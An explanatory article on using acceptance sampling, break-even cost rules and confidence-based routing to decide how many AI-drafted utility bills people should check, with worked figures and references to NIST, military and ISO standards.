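Manufacturers call this kind of review acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet, because none would have been left to ship, but shipping them all untested would have risked failures in battle. Checking a bill doesn't use it up, but NIST also gives the cost and time of checking everything as reasons to sample, and both fit billing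 well.

The supplier drafts the whole run of bills and holds it. Software then picks some bills at random, and reviewers check each one as thoroughly as they would under per-item approval. If the number of defects is within a set limit, the supplier corrects the defective bills and releases the run. If it is over the limit, the supplier keeps the run on hold and investigates or rechecks it. The supplier has to set the limit before anyone sees the results, because a manager whose run is late and one defect over the limit will be tempted to explain that defect away.

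In a random sample, every bill has the same chance of being selected. The first few hundred bills on a list might all come from one region or tariff, so they may not represent the rest. Taking every 20th bill usually works, but it can produce an unrepresentative sample if the list has a repeating pattern.

### How many bills to check

Suppose the supplier wants to be 95% sure of seeing at least one defective bill if the defect rate reaches 2%, which would mean 3,920 wrong bills in the run. Each bill drawn is good with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n bills in the sample are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The supplier wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

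(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a defect rate of 2%, this gives 2.996 / 0.0202 = 148.3, so the supplier has to check 149 bills. A simple approximation is 3 divided by the defect rate.

| Defect rate the supplier wants to notice | Bills to check for a 95% chance of seeing at least one defect |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the run. As long as the sample is a small part of the run, checking 149 bills gives as much assurance about a run of 196,000 as about one of 9,800. Large runs therefore need relatively little checking, but a supplier that splits the month into 20 daily runs and wants the same assurance about each has to check 2,980 bills instead of 149. Checking daily means it can find a fault on the day it starts.

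### Allowing for a few defects

A sample of 149 bills is large enough to detect a bad run, but it also produces too many false alarms. At the normal defect rate of 0.306%, the chance of drawing at least one defective bill is 1 − 0.99694¹⁴⁹, or 37%. If the supplier held a run whenever it found a defect in the sample, it would hold more than a third of normal runs.

The remedy is to check more bills and tolerate a few defects. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls this an (n, c) plan: check n bills and reject the run if more than c are defective. The chance of releasing a run is the chance of finding c defects or fewer:

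P(release) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bills out of n. With 390 bills and up to three defects allowed, the supplier still holds 95% of runs with a 2% defect rate, but only 3% of normal ones.

| Defect rate in the run | Chance of a hold: 149 bills, hold at one defect | Chance of a hold: 390 bills, hold at four defects |
|---|---|---|
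| 0.1% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.306% (normal) | 37% | 3% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 95% | 95% |
| 3% | 99% | Over 99% |

The operating characteristic curve plots the chance of release against the defect rate, and NIST describes it as the main tool for examining a plan. This plan is weak at defect rates around 1%. A run with that rate contains 1,960 defective bills, more than three times the normal number, and the supplier would release it 45% of the time. If the manager drew a new sample whenever the first one failed, and released the run if the second passed, the chance of release would rise to 70%.

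### Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

These figures apply only if reviewers find every defect in the sample. If they find only 70%, a run with 2% defective bills appears to have 1.4%, so the supplier needs to sample about 557 bills (390 / 0.7) to get the same protection. At three minutes each, checking them takes about 28 hours, which five reviewers can do in a day.

If inattentive reviewers catch only 30% of defects, the supplier will hold a run with a 2% defect rate only 43% of the time, even with a sample of 557 bills. The supplier therefore needs to measure the detection rate, for instance with seeded errors, before choosing the sample size.

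False alarms can make the supplier hold good runs. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of good bills, a sample of 557 will contain between five and six false defects on average, and the supplier will hold about 90% of normal runs. This makes the sampling plan useless, although the same false alarm rate would be only a moderate nuisance under per-item approval. A second person should confirm each reported defect before it counts, which takes little time because there are so few.

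### Two wrong verdicts and the acceptable quality limit

The supplier can make two mistakes: holding a run that was good enough, or releasing one that was not. NIST calls the chance of the first the producer's risk and the chance of the second the consumer's risk, and says companies typically set each between 1% and 20%. The names come from factories and fit billing less well, because an unnecessary hold also delays the bills of 196,000 customers.

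Each risk refers to a particular defect rate. The acceptable quality limit (AQL) is the worst average defect rate, over a continuing series of runs, that the supplier considers satisfactory. The lot tolerance percent defective is a higher defect rate, and the supplier wants to release runs with that rate only rarely. In the example, the supplier might set these at 0.3% and 2%. The sample of 557 then gives a producer's risk of about 3% and a consumer's risk of about 5%.

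An AQL is not permission to send a certain number of wrong bills. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which also covered records and administrative procedures, warned that choosing an AQL gave the contractor no right to supply any defective unit. A customer with a wrong bill is owed a correction whether the month's defect rate was 0.1% or 1%. The AQL also gives little information about a single run. The operating characteristic curve shows how likely a bad run is to get through.

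The military standard adjusted the amount of checking to recent results. If inspectors rejected two lots (batches) within five or fewer consecutive lots, they had to use a stricter plan until they had accepted five in a row. If they rejected five lots under the stricter plan, sampling stopped until the contractor had corrected the cause. After accepting ten lots with few defects, they could use a smaller sample if production was steady. A supplier with one billing run a month would need almost a year to qualify for the smaller sample, so these rules work better with daily or weekly runs.

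The military later withdrew the standard, but Vandenbemden (2026) traces the current American and international standards back to it. The international one, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), keeps the rules for switching between stricter and lighter checks and adds a procedure for skipping some lots when quality has been consistently good. According to ISO, part of the purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer, whose lots may be refused. Software can't be pressured this way, so for this to work in billing, a held run has to cause trouble for the team that chose the AI model and maintains the tariff table, not just for the reviewers.

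### What happens to a held run

In double sampling, the supplier releases the run if the first sample is clearly good and holds it if the sample is clearly bad. Otherwise, it draws a second sample and decides on the combined number of defects. For example, the supplier might check 250 bills, release the run if it finds no more than one defect, and hold it if it finds four or more. If it finds two or three, it checks another 250 and holds the run if the total reaches five. If reviewers find every defect, the supplier will hold about 2% of normal runs and almost 95% of runs with a 2% defect rate, much like the plan with 390 bills. But in a normal run it will check an average of 293 bills.

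The rule allows for a second sample, and defects in the first still count, so this differs from drawing new samples until one passes. The drawback is that the supplier can't know in advance how many reviewers it will need on a given day.

Once the supplier decides to hold the run, the traditional factory response is to inspect every item and replace the defective ones. Doing this for the routine bills would take 9,800 hours. In normal months, occasional false alarms would add an average of about 320 hours a month to the 28 hours for the sample.

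Rechecking everything is also less thorough than it sounds. NIST gives a formula for the average outgoing quality, the long-run share of defective items that reach customers:

AOQ = P(release) × p × (N − n) / N

where N is the size of the run. The formula assumes that a full inspection removes every defect. On that assumption, the average with the 390-bill plan never exceeds about 0.5%, and the worst case is a defect rate of around 0.75%, because the supplier catches and cleans up most runs that are much worse. Real reviewers would leave some defects behind. If attentive reviewers rechecked a run with 3,920 defective bills, they would still miss 1,176, about twice as many as customers receive in a normal month.

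It is usually better to look for a common cause first. If all four defective bills in the sample are on the same tariff, and that tariff covers a tenth of customers, a shared fault is likely. With ten tariffs of equal size, four unrelated defects would all fall on the same tariff about one time in 1,000. The supplier can then correct the tariff table, recalculate the affected bills and take a new sample from them. If the four defects have nothing in common, the AI may be making more isolated errors than before, and the supplier may have to recheck the run or redraft it with an earlier version of the model.

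When a run passes, most isolated errors reach customers. The 557 bills in the sample contain fewer than two defects on average, and attentive reviewers stop about one of them, leaving about 599 in the bills that are sent. Sampling protects customers against unusually bad runs but removes almost none of the errors in a normal one.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Some suppliers may send bills throughout the day and so have no complete run to hold. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for factories that produce items continuously. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, the inspector checks every item until i in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction f. As soon as she finds a defect, she goes back to checking every item.

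The amount of checking therefore depends on what the inspector finds. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average length of each phase for a constant defect rate, with each item equally likely to be defective whatever came before it. Full checking lasts

u = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p × (1 − p)ⁱ)

items, and sampling lasts v = 1 / (f × p) items. The inspector checks all the items in the first phase and a fraction f in the second, so the average share she checks is

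F = (u + f × v) / (u + v) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With i = 100 and f = 5%, the share rises steeply as quality falls. The table assumes that reviewers find every defect in the bills they check.

| Defect rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share of bills checked | Defect rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 117 bills | 6,667 bills | 7% | 0.28% |
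| 1% | 173 bills | 2,000 bills | 13% | 0.87% |
| 3% | 668 bills | 667 bills | 53% | 1.42% |
| 10% | Over 370,000 bills | 200 bills | Almost 100% | Under 0.01% |

In the high-risk group, where 10% of bills are defective, reviewers would almost never see 100 good bills in a row, so they would end up checking nearly all 4,000. They would check about 7% of routine bills at the normal defect rate. Whatever the defect rate, no more than about 1.5% of bills would be defective after review in the long run.

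Reviewers who miss defects weaken this plan because they approve some of the defective bills they check and return to full checking less often. At a true defect rate of 3%, attentive reviewers (d = 70%) would check 31% of bills, compared with 53% for reviewers who caught every defect, and the defect rate after review would be 2.4%. Inattentive reviewers would check only 12%, leaving a defect rate of 2.9%. A reviewer who approves everything would check the first 100 bills and then only one in 20 from then on. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling*, an American industrial standard, therefore provides for sample checks on items that inspectors have already passed during full checking.

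Sampling is better at stopping a sudden systematic error. When reviewers check 5% of bills at random, an average of 19 defective bills go out before a reviewer draws one. This holds whether the fault affects every bill or one in ten. If reviewers recognise the error only 70% of the time, about 28 go out before they catch it. A wrong tariff table that would otherwise have affected 20,000 bills could therefore do little damage, provided the reviewer can see the mistake and the supplier stops to find its cause.

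Dodge assumed that the defect rate stayed constant. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a higher one. Using the formula in Hryniewicz's survey, (1 − f) / (1 + i × f), the limit in the example is 15.8%, about ten times the original. The worst case is a stream that is perfect during full checking and entirely defective during sampling. Each cycle would then contain 100 good bills and an average of 20 bad ones, of which 19 would go out unchecked. Hryniewicz mentions a comparison of this case to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector. Billing has no such adversary, but a supplier could come close to the worst case if it always introduced tariff changes just after reviewers had gone back to sampling.

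Hryniewicz thinks the plan's weakest point is that a single defect triggers full checking. At the normal defect rate, this would happen about 29 times a month, and each time the supplier would suddenly need more reviewers. In a later version by Dodge and Torrey, inspectors keep sampling after the first defect and return to full checking only if they find another soon afterwards. In a further version, they also check the four items immediately after the first defect, which would quickly expose a fault that affects every bill.

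### Sampling by customer group

A sample of the whole run contains few bills from any small group of customers. Suppose a fault spoils the bills of all 500 households with an unusual combination of meters. These are about 0.26% of routine bills, so a sample of 557 would miss all of them about a quarter of the time. The supplier holds the run only if it finds at least four defects in the sample, which would happen only about 18% of the time, even counting the normal defects.

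The mobile operator O2 had a fault of this kind. ISPreview reports that from at least January 2012 to March 2019, O2 took duplicate final payments from customers who ended their contracts on a Saturday or Sunday and still had a bill to pay. Commsrisk puts the number overcharged at 93,259, or roughly 1,100 a month, and the total at £959,706, or about £10 each. A random sample of all O2's bills would have included few of theirs.

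The supplier can divide the run into groups, or strata, and draw a separate sample from each. The Department of Defense's standard allowed inspectors to make each sample proportional to the size of its group. A proportional share of the 557-bill sample would include only one or two bills from the 500 households, so a small group needs more than its share. If all the group's bills are wrong and reviewers have a 70% chance of recognising the fault on each, checking five bills gives a 99.8% chance of catching it. If half are wrong, checking seven gives a 95% chance. These chances are lower if the fault is hard to see, because reviewers may miss it on every bill for the same reason.

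Unequal samples need weighting before anyone uses them to estimate the overall defect rate. Suppose reviewers find 2 defects in 500 routine bills and 10 in 100 high-risk ones. Simply adding the two gives 12 in 600, or 2%. But routine bills are 98% of the total, so the correct estimate is

0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.59%

Choosing the groups is harder. Meter type, tariff, payment method and recent change of address are obvious candidates, but few people would have thought of customers who leave at a weekend with a bill outstanding. Combining characteristics also multiplies the number of groups. Ten tariffs, three meter types, four payment methods and a weekday/weekend split produce 240 groups, so taking seven bills from each would mean checking 1,680 bills.

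### Sampling by amount

Auditors often give every pound, rather than every document, the same chance of selection. At £77.50 each, the routine bills total about £15.2 million. If software puts them in random order and selects the bill that contains every 27,000th pound, it will pick about 560 bills, and a £775 bill will be ten times as likely to be picked as a £77.50 one. The supplier's reviewers then spend more of their time on bills where a mistake could cost the most. The supplier can't apply the rule of holding the run at four defects to this sample, because that rule assumes every bill has the same chance of selection.

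This method is good at finding overcharges but poor at finding bills that are too low. A £0 bill can't be selected, even if the customer owes £300 and will have to pay it all at once later. The supplier could instead select bills by the size of the change from the previous bill, or sample very small bills separately. For corrections, it should add the charges and credits together rather than subtract one from the other, so that a £600 charge with a £580 credit counts as £1,180 rather than £20.

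### Checking before or after release

A supplier that checks a sample of bills before sending them can stop a faulty run, but it has to hold every bill until the check is finished. Sampling after the bills go out avoids this delay, and the supplier can still correct the bills and prevent the same fault next month. However, some customers may already have paid the wrong amount or complained. If the supplier sends bills several days before it collects payment, it can check a sample in between and stop collection if it finds a fault.

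Reviewers also have better evidence when they check bills later. A month after the supplier sends an estimated bill, for example, they may have a real meter reading to compare it with. This makes later checks useful for estimating the defect rate. NIST distinguishes that from the main purpose of acceptance sampling, which is to decide whether to accept a run.

AI can help with that estimate without replacing the human check. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes using a language model to rate every output of an AI system while people rate a random sample. The human ratings correct the model's, and Kim shows how to choose the size of both samples. The simplest calculation adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the sample to the model's defect rate for all bills. Suppose the model marks 0.5% of all bills as defective. In a random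 sample of 1,000, people find two defects that the model missed and clear one bill that it wrongly marked. The corrected estimate is 0.5% + 1/1,000, or 0.6%. The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, because the bills people check are chosen at random, but an inaccurate model saves little human work. The calculation also treats human verdicts as correct, so the estimate leaves out errors that people miss.

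A company can also compare totals at little cost. Ofcom's *Metering and Billing Direction* (2014), which applies to British telephone and internet companies, lists typical ways to detect gross billing errors, including comparing a bill with the customer's earlier bills, comparing a run's total value with similar past runs and having people recalculate a representative sample. Comparisons with past bills cover every customer, but they detect only large deviations. If a wrong tariff raised 20,000 of the routine bills by 8%, the run's total would rise by about 0.8%, which a spell of cold weather could easily hide.

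### When the model or the tariff changes

Good results from earlier runs are useful evidence only if the supplier still produces bills in the same way. A new tariff, a reworded instruction to the language model or an update from the model's provider can suddenly change the defect rate. ASTM's standard requires a process capable of stable quality, and ISO tells users to apply its sampling plans separately to each production process.

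Sampling old and new models' drafts together can hide a rise in the new model's defect rate. Suppose a supplier uses a new model for half the run, and its defect rate is 2% while the old model's remains at 0.306%. The whole run then has a defect rate of about 1.2%, and with a sample of 557 bills the supplier would hold it only about two-thirds of the time. If the supplier drew all 557 bills from the new model's half, it would hold that half 95% of the time.

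After a change, the supplier could restart Dodge's plan by checking every bill until 100 in a row pass. If checkers catch every defect, that result rules out only defect rates above about 3% at the 95% level. If they catch 70% of defects, it rules out only rates above about 4%. Both figures are at least ten times the normal rate for routine bills, so the supplier should also draw a full-sized sample from the first run after the change, even if the previous ten runs were good enough to qualify for a smaller one.

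## When to approve every bill, when to sample and when to combine them

Sampling is cheap but lets through nearly all the isolated errors in a normal run. Approving every bill stops most of them but costs £300,000 a month in the running example. To choose between the two methods, the supplier has to compare the cost of a check with the loss it expects the check to prevent.

### The break-even rule

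If nobody checks a bill, the expected loss is p × K, the chance that the bill is defective multiplied by the average cost of an escaped error. If a reviewer checks it, the supplier pays c, and she still misses a share 1 − d of the defective bills. Checking is therefore cheaper when

c + p × (1 − d) × K < p × K

which simplifies to

p × d × K > c

The supplier has to correct a defective bill whether a reviewer or a customer finds it, so the correction cost cancels out and K should include only the extra loss from sending the bill. The cost of false alarms belongs on the right-hand side, with c.

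Checking a high-risk bill prevents an average loss of £8.40 (10% × 70% × £120), compared with about 4p for a routine bill (0.306% × 70% × £20).

| Bills that a person approves | Review cost per month | Loss prevented | Loss remaining | Review cost plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £0 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| All 200,000 | £300,000 | £42,000 | £18,000 | £318,000 |
| Only the 4,000 high-risk bills | £6,000 | £33,600 | £26,400 | £32,400 |

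Approving every bill costs far more than approving none. Most of the benefit comes from approving high-risk bills, and extending approval to routine bills costs another £294,000 but prevents only £8,400 more in losses. Approval breaks even at a defect rate of c / (d × K). For routine bills this is about 10.7%, which is 35 times their actual rate. For high-risk bills it is 1.8%, compared with an actual rate of 10%.

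### How far the assumptions can move

Since every figure in the example is assumed, it matters how wrong they would have to be to change the decision.

| Assumption changed | High-risk: review cost | High-risk: loss prevented | Routine: review cost | Routine: loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £6,000 | £33,600 | £294,000 | £8,400 |
| d is 30% instead of 70% | £6,000 | £14,400 | £294,000 | £3,600 |
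| K is ten times as large | £6,000 | £336,000 | £294,000 | £84,000 |
| High-risk bills take 15 minutes each | £30,000 | £33,600 | £294,000 | £8,400 |
| High-risk bills take 15 minutes and d is 30% | £30,000 | £14,400 | £294,000 | £3,600 |

Approving routine bills doesn't pay in any of these cases. It would pay only if an escaped error on a routine bill cost more than £700, rather than £20. Approving high-risk bills at three minutes each pays as long as reviewers stop more than 12.5% of the defects.

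The result for high-risk bills is much less secure if each check takes 15 minutes, because reviewers then have to stop at least 62.5% of the defects to cover the cost. A longer check should catch more defects, but may not catch enough to justify the extra cost. If reviewers stop 30% of defects in three minutes and 70% in 15, the short check leaves the supplier £8,400 better off than no check, and the long one only £3,600. The supplier would do better to use the long check only for the back-bills with the most at stake.

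### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming set out an earlier version of this rule in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it for a factory that buys parts. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. If the average share of defective parts is below that ratio, the factory should inspect nothing, and if it is above, the factory should inspect everything. Deming assumed that inspection finds every defect, so his rule is the break-even rule with d equal to 1.

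One of his examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and a later repair $30, so testing every circuit saved money only if more than 1% were bad, and just 0.015% were. The company was wasting almost 30 cents on each circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, about a third of the defect rate in the supplier's routine bills. The store still did best to check every transaction, because a missed error cost 2,000 times as much as a check, compared with 13 times for a routine bill.

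Under this rule, the supplier has no reason to check only a sample of bills. If every bill has the same known chance of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then whenever checking one bill is worth the cost, checking all of them is too. A sample wouldn't help the supplier decide whether to check the rest either, because any errors in it would be due to chance and wouldn't help predict errors in the remaining bills.

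A sample is useful only when the defect rate is uncertain, and Deming's rule assumes the rate is known. Papadakis, who tested the rule on manufacturing examples, points out that it applies only if the factory monitors the process continuously and makes no batches while it is out of control. SPC for Excel adds that even in the "no inspection" case, a factory has to inspect enough parts to know that the process is still stable. Deming's aim was to improve processes until full inspection could stop, but in several of Papadakis's examples it remained necessary indefinitely. Back-bills may also need full inspection indefinitely.

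### What a sample is worth

Suppose the supplier changes its AI model and thinks there is an 80% chance that the routine defect rate has stayed at 0.306% and a 20% chance that it has risen to 15%. The expected rate is 3.2%, which is below break-even, so without more information the supplier would check nothing. But it can first check a sample of 557 bills for about £840 to find out which rate applies, then approve every bill only if the rate has risen. In that case, full approval saves £117,600 more than it costs. With a 20% chance of this, sampling first is worth about £23,500 on average, before the cost of the sample.

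The gain from catching a sudden fault is larger. If a wrong tariff table spoils 20,000 routine bills at £20 each, the loss is £400,000. The sample would contain about 57 of those bills, so the supplier would almost certainly hold the run if reviewers can recognise the fault. Sampling also stops about 3% of normal runs by mistake. If investigating each false alarm cost £5,000, sampling would cost about £990 a month in total. Preventing one such fault every 34 years would cover that cost.

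Darapaneni and colleagues give another reason for checking only some items, which is that unreviewed errors can feed on each other. An uncorrected meter reading, for example, becomes the starting point for the next bill. In their model, the expected cost per action is

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the result is all or none, as in Deming's rule. If it is high enough, the best choice lies in between. For routine bills h is about 6p, so errors would have to spread strongly enough to make an unreviewed bill about 13 times as harmful before partial review reduced the total cost. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters.

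### The case for approving every bill

A new system has no record from which to estimate its defect rate, and a short record without faults is weak evidence. For deliveries of parts, Baudin (2017) recommends Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that all fault rates are equally likely at the start. After L good deliveries, the chance that the next one is good is then (L + 1) / (L + 2). Applied to bill runs, the rule gives a one-third chance of a fault in the next run after one clean run, and a 7% chance after a year of clean monthly runs. The starting assumption is probably too pessimistic for tested billing software, but the calculation shows why a supplier shouldn't conclude from a few good months that its system is safe.

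This argument justifies checking a new system thoroughly, but not necessarily checking every bill. Full approval becomes worth its cost when 10.7% of bills are defective. If the first run had that defect rate, a sample of 557 would contain about 60 defective bills. The supplier could also start with 2,000 customers and approve each of their bills, at a cost of £3,000 in total, which would show reviewers kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for.

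Another argument is that averages hide serious harm. A £300 overcharge may be a nuisance to one household and leave another unable to buy food. Suppose K is £1,000 for customers the supplier knows to be vulnerable. Even at the normal defect rate, approving routine bills for 2,000 of them would cost £3,000 a month and prevent about £4,300 of loss, so these customers belong in the high-risk group.

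Some vulnerable customers don't tell their supplier, so their bills remain among the routine ones. If one defective routine bill in 100 caused a loss of £5,000, the average loss K would rise from £20 to about £70 and the break-even defect rate would fall to about 3%, which is still ten times the actual rate. Someone who thinks some harms should never be weighed against review costs could still favour approving every bill, but attentive reviewers would miss 30% of these errors, so some customers could still be harmed.

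Direct debits make errors more expensive, because the supplier may take the money before the customer has seen the bill. Instead of checking more bills, the supplier can reduce the cost of an error (K) by sending the bill several days before collecting payment and holding any payment far above the usual amount.

The strongest objection to the break-even rule is that the supplier does the calculation, and it pays all of c but bears only part of K. Customers bear the rest in lost time, worry and missed payments. A 15-minute check of a high-risk bill costs £7.50 and prevents an average loss of £8.40. If half of that loss falls on customers and the supplier counts only its own £4.20, it will skip the check. The rule gives the right answer only if K includes customers' losses.

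### The case for sampling

Sampling lets the supplier spend much more time on each bill it checks. Checking 557 bills at 15 minutes each takes only 139 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for approving all 200,000 at three minutes each. Fifteen minutes is enough time to open the contract, the original meter reading and the earlier bills every time.

Errors are just as rare in the sample as in the whole run, so the reviewers' attention may still fade. But seeding errors costs far less with sampling. The supplier can make 10% of the sampled queue defective by adding 60 errors for about £540, whereas with per-item approval it would spend about £9,000 to reach 1%.

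Careless checking does more harm when reviewers check only a sample, because each routine bill in the sample represents about 350 others. If reviewers were inattentive, the supplier would release most runs in which 2% of the bills are defective when using sampling, but reviewers who checked every bill just as carelessly would still stop 30% of the defective ones.

Approving every bill produces more evidence about the causes of errors than sampling does, if reviewers record what they find. Attentive reviewers would stop about 420 defective routine bills a month, while those checking the sample would find about one. A fault that affected ten bills a month would appear seven times in the approval log and probably never in the sample. Supporters of sampling argue that it leads the supplier to the cause of an error, because a failed sample stops the run and somebody has to find out why, whereas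 an approver corrects the bill and moves on. With approval, someone would have to analyse the log to notice a pattern, because each of the 84 reviewers would stop only about five of the 420 bills.

### Isolated and systematic errors compared

The two methods are good at stopping different errors. The figures below assume attentive reviewers.

| Arrangement | Isolated defects that reach customers in a normal month | If a wrong tariff table spoils 20,000 routine bills |
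|---|---|---|
| Approve every bill | 300 | Few escape if a reviewer stops the run, about 6,000 if reviewers correct bills one at a time |
| Approve only high-risk bills | 720 | All 20,000 escape, unless a reviewer notices the fault in a high-risk bill |
| Sample routine bills only | 999 | The supplier almost certainly holds the run |
| Approve high-risk bills and sample routine ones | 719 | The supplier almost certainly holds the run |

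None of the four arrangements would catch an error that reviewers share with the billing system. For example, if reviewers check the rate against the same wrong tariff table that the system used, they will approve all 20,000 bills under per-item approval and find nothing unusual in the sample.

### A combined design

The supplier can run its cheapest checks first and have people review only the bills that justify the cost of their time.

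Software first recomputes every amount with fixed rules, using the unit rate from the contract. It compares the opening reading with the previous bill's closing reading and checks that the figures in the explanation match those on the bill. It also rejects any charge for energy used more than 12 months ago unless someone has recorded an exception. This costs almost nothing per bill, so the supplier can do it for all 200,000 bills. It won't catch a mistyped reading if both bills contain the same mistake.

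Next, software holds outliers, such as an invoice for $16.6 million or a bill three times as high as last year's. It should test charges and credits separately, because they can cancel out in the total. The break-even rule can help set the limits. Suppose the limits catch 1,000 routine bills a month, 5% of them are defective, and each undetected error costs £100 because the amounts are large. Checking these bills costs £1,500 and prevents £3,500 of loss. If each undetected error cost the ordinary £20, checking would prevent only £700 of loss, and the supplier should loosen the limits.

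A person then approves each high-risk bill, with its source records shown alongside. High-risk bills include corrections, back-bills, large adjustments and the bills of customers known to be vulnerable. The supplier should select them by p × d × K rather than by amount alone, since a small back-bill with a doubtful history may need more attention than a large bill based on a smart meter.

The supplier draws a random sample from the remaining bills and checks it before releasing the run. The sample has to include bills that passed every automated test, because checking these is the only way to find errors the tests miss.

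If the sample fails, the supplier holds the run, looks for the cause and returns bills of the affected kind to full approval until a new sample passes. Returning the whole run to full approval would usually be a mistake. At a 2% defect rate, approving all 196,000 routine bills costs £294,000 and prevents about £55,000 of loss. But if all the defects are on one of ten equally common tariffs, 20% of that tariff's bills are wrong, and approving only the bills on that tariff prevents the same loss for £29,400. If one wrong table caused all the defects, correcting it and recalculating the bills is cheaper still.

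People check 4,000 high-risk bills, 1,000 outliers and a sample of 557, which together make up fewer than 3% of all bills. In a normal month, these checks cost about £8,300 and the loss from undetected errors is about £22,900. The total of about £31,200 is roughly a tenth of the cost of approving every bill. Three reviewers could do the work, not counting extra time for difficult cases.

### Routing by the model's confidence

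A supplier can also have the AI model estimate how likely each draft is to be right and send only the doubtful ones to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this method, called selective prediction, to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a system should withhold a decision, given the penalties for errors and refusals. The break-even rule gives a similar threshold for a single bill if p is the chance that that draft is wrong. A routine bill should go to a person if the model's confidence is below about 89%, and a high-risk bill if it is below about 98%.

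These limits make sense only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about 95% of the bills with a score of 95% are right. The supplier has to test this on bills that people have checked. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to do so. For each possible threshold, the method estimates the error rate among the answers it would accept and calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be. It then chooses the least strict threshold that still meets the target. If 2 of 1,000 accepted bills are wrong, the observed error rate is 0.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.63% with 95% confidence, so the threshold would fail a target of 0.5%.

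Two equally accurate models can differ in how well their confidence scores identify their mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and a rule determined which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. On 200,000 bills, that difference would mean 19,200 more reviews, or £28,800 a month. A target of 76% is far too low for billing, but the comparison shows why a supplier should test the confidence scores as well as the drafts.

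*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent benefit of training a model to hold back when it is unsure comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to hold back. A new model may therefore make fewer billing errors but be no better at flagging the ones it does make.

The scores also have to be very selective to be worth using on routine bills. Suppose the supplier sends reviewers the 10% of bills with the lowest confidence scores, and these 19,600 bills contain 60% of the defects. Fewer than 2% of those bills are defective, and reviewing them costs £29,400 to prevent about £5,000 of loss. If the 2,000 lowest-scoring bills contained half the defects, 15% of those bills would be defective, and reviewing them would cost £3,000 and prevent £4,200 of loss.

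Reviewers won't catch every error the model passes to them. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025), in which models pass difficult questions to people, assumes the human expert is always right and leaves human error to later research. If a model flags 90% of defective bills and reviewers stop 70% of those, 37% of all defective bills still go out.

When there isn't enough time to check every doubtful bill, sorting by confidence alone can waste effort. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. Reviewers could check only 144. The paper compared ranking answers by risk of error with a ranking that also accounted for how easily someone could correct the error and how serious it was, much as the break-even rule combines p, d and K. Both methods selected nearly the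 same number of wrong answers, but the second selected about 102 that the available evidence could correct, compared with 43 for the first.

The second method also left more serious errors unchecked, because they were often harder to repair. Park and colleagues gave no credit for stopping an answer without correcting it, but in billing that is often the most useful thing a reviewer can do. She can hold a doubtful back-bill without knowing the right amount. The study simulated the corrections with fixed rules, so it doesn't show what human reviewers would achieve.

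The main weakness of confidence routing is that a wrong bill can get a high score. If a reading is mistyped, every later step can still be correct and the draft may score 99%. A wrong tariff table could produce 20,000 high-scoring drafts, and none would go to a person. Confidence routing is therefore least reliable for the faults that can do the most damage. The supplier still has to sample high-scoring bills at random and include them when it measures the defect rate.

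### Automated medical coding

The closest current parallel is American medical billing, where staff translate a doctor's notes into standard codes that determine what an insurer pays. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says that tools that suggest codes for human review are already widely used. Newer tools can assign codes without a person.

Enter, a vendor, describes the same routing by confidence, in which charts with high scores go through automatically and the rest go to a human coder. It cites accuracy of 92–97% for common, well-structured visits and 82–90% for complex hospital stays. In *Building the Foundation for Success*, Buck (2026) tells radiology managers that they will struggle to get a high share of claims billed without human review unless they first improve things like report templates.

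Some providers let most claims through without human review. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that Your Health, which handles more than a million patient visits a year, introduced an automated coding system in October 2025 and now codes 95.5% of visits without human involvement. That would leave about 45,000 visits a year for people to code. The 95.5% figure comes from the organisation itself and measures how often the software finished coding a visit, not whether the codes were correct.

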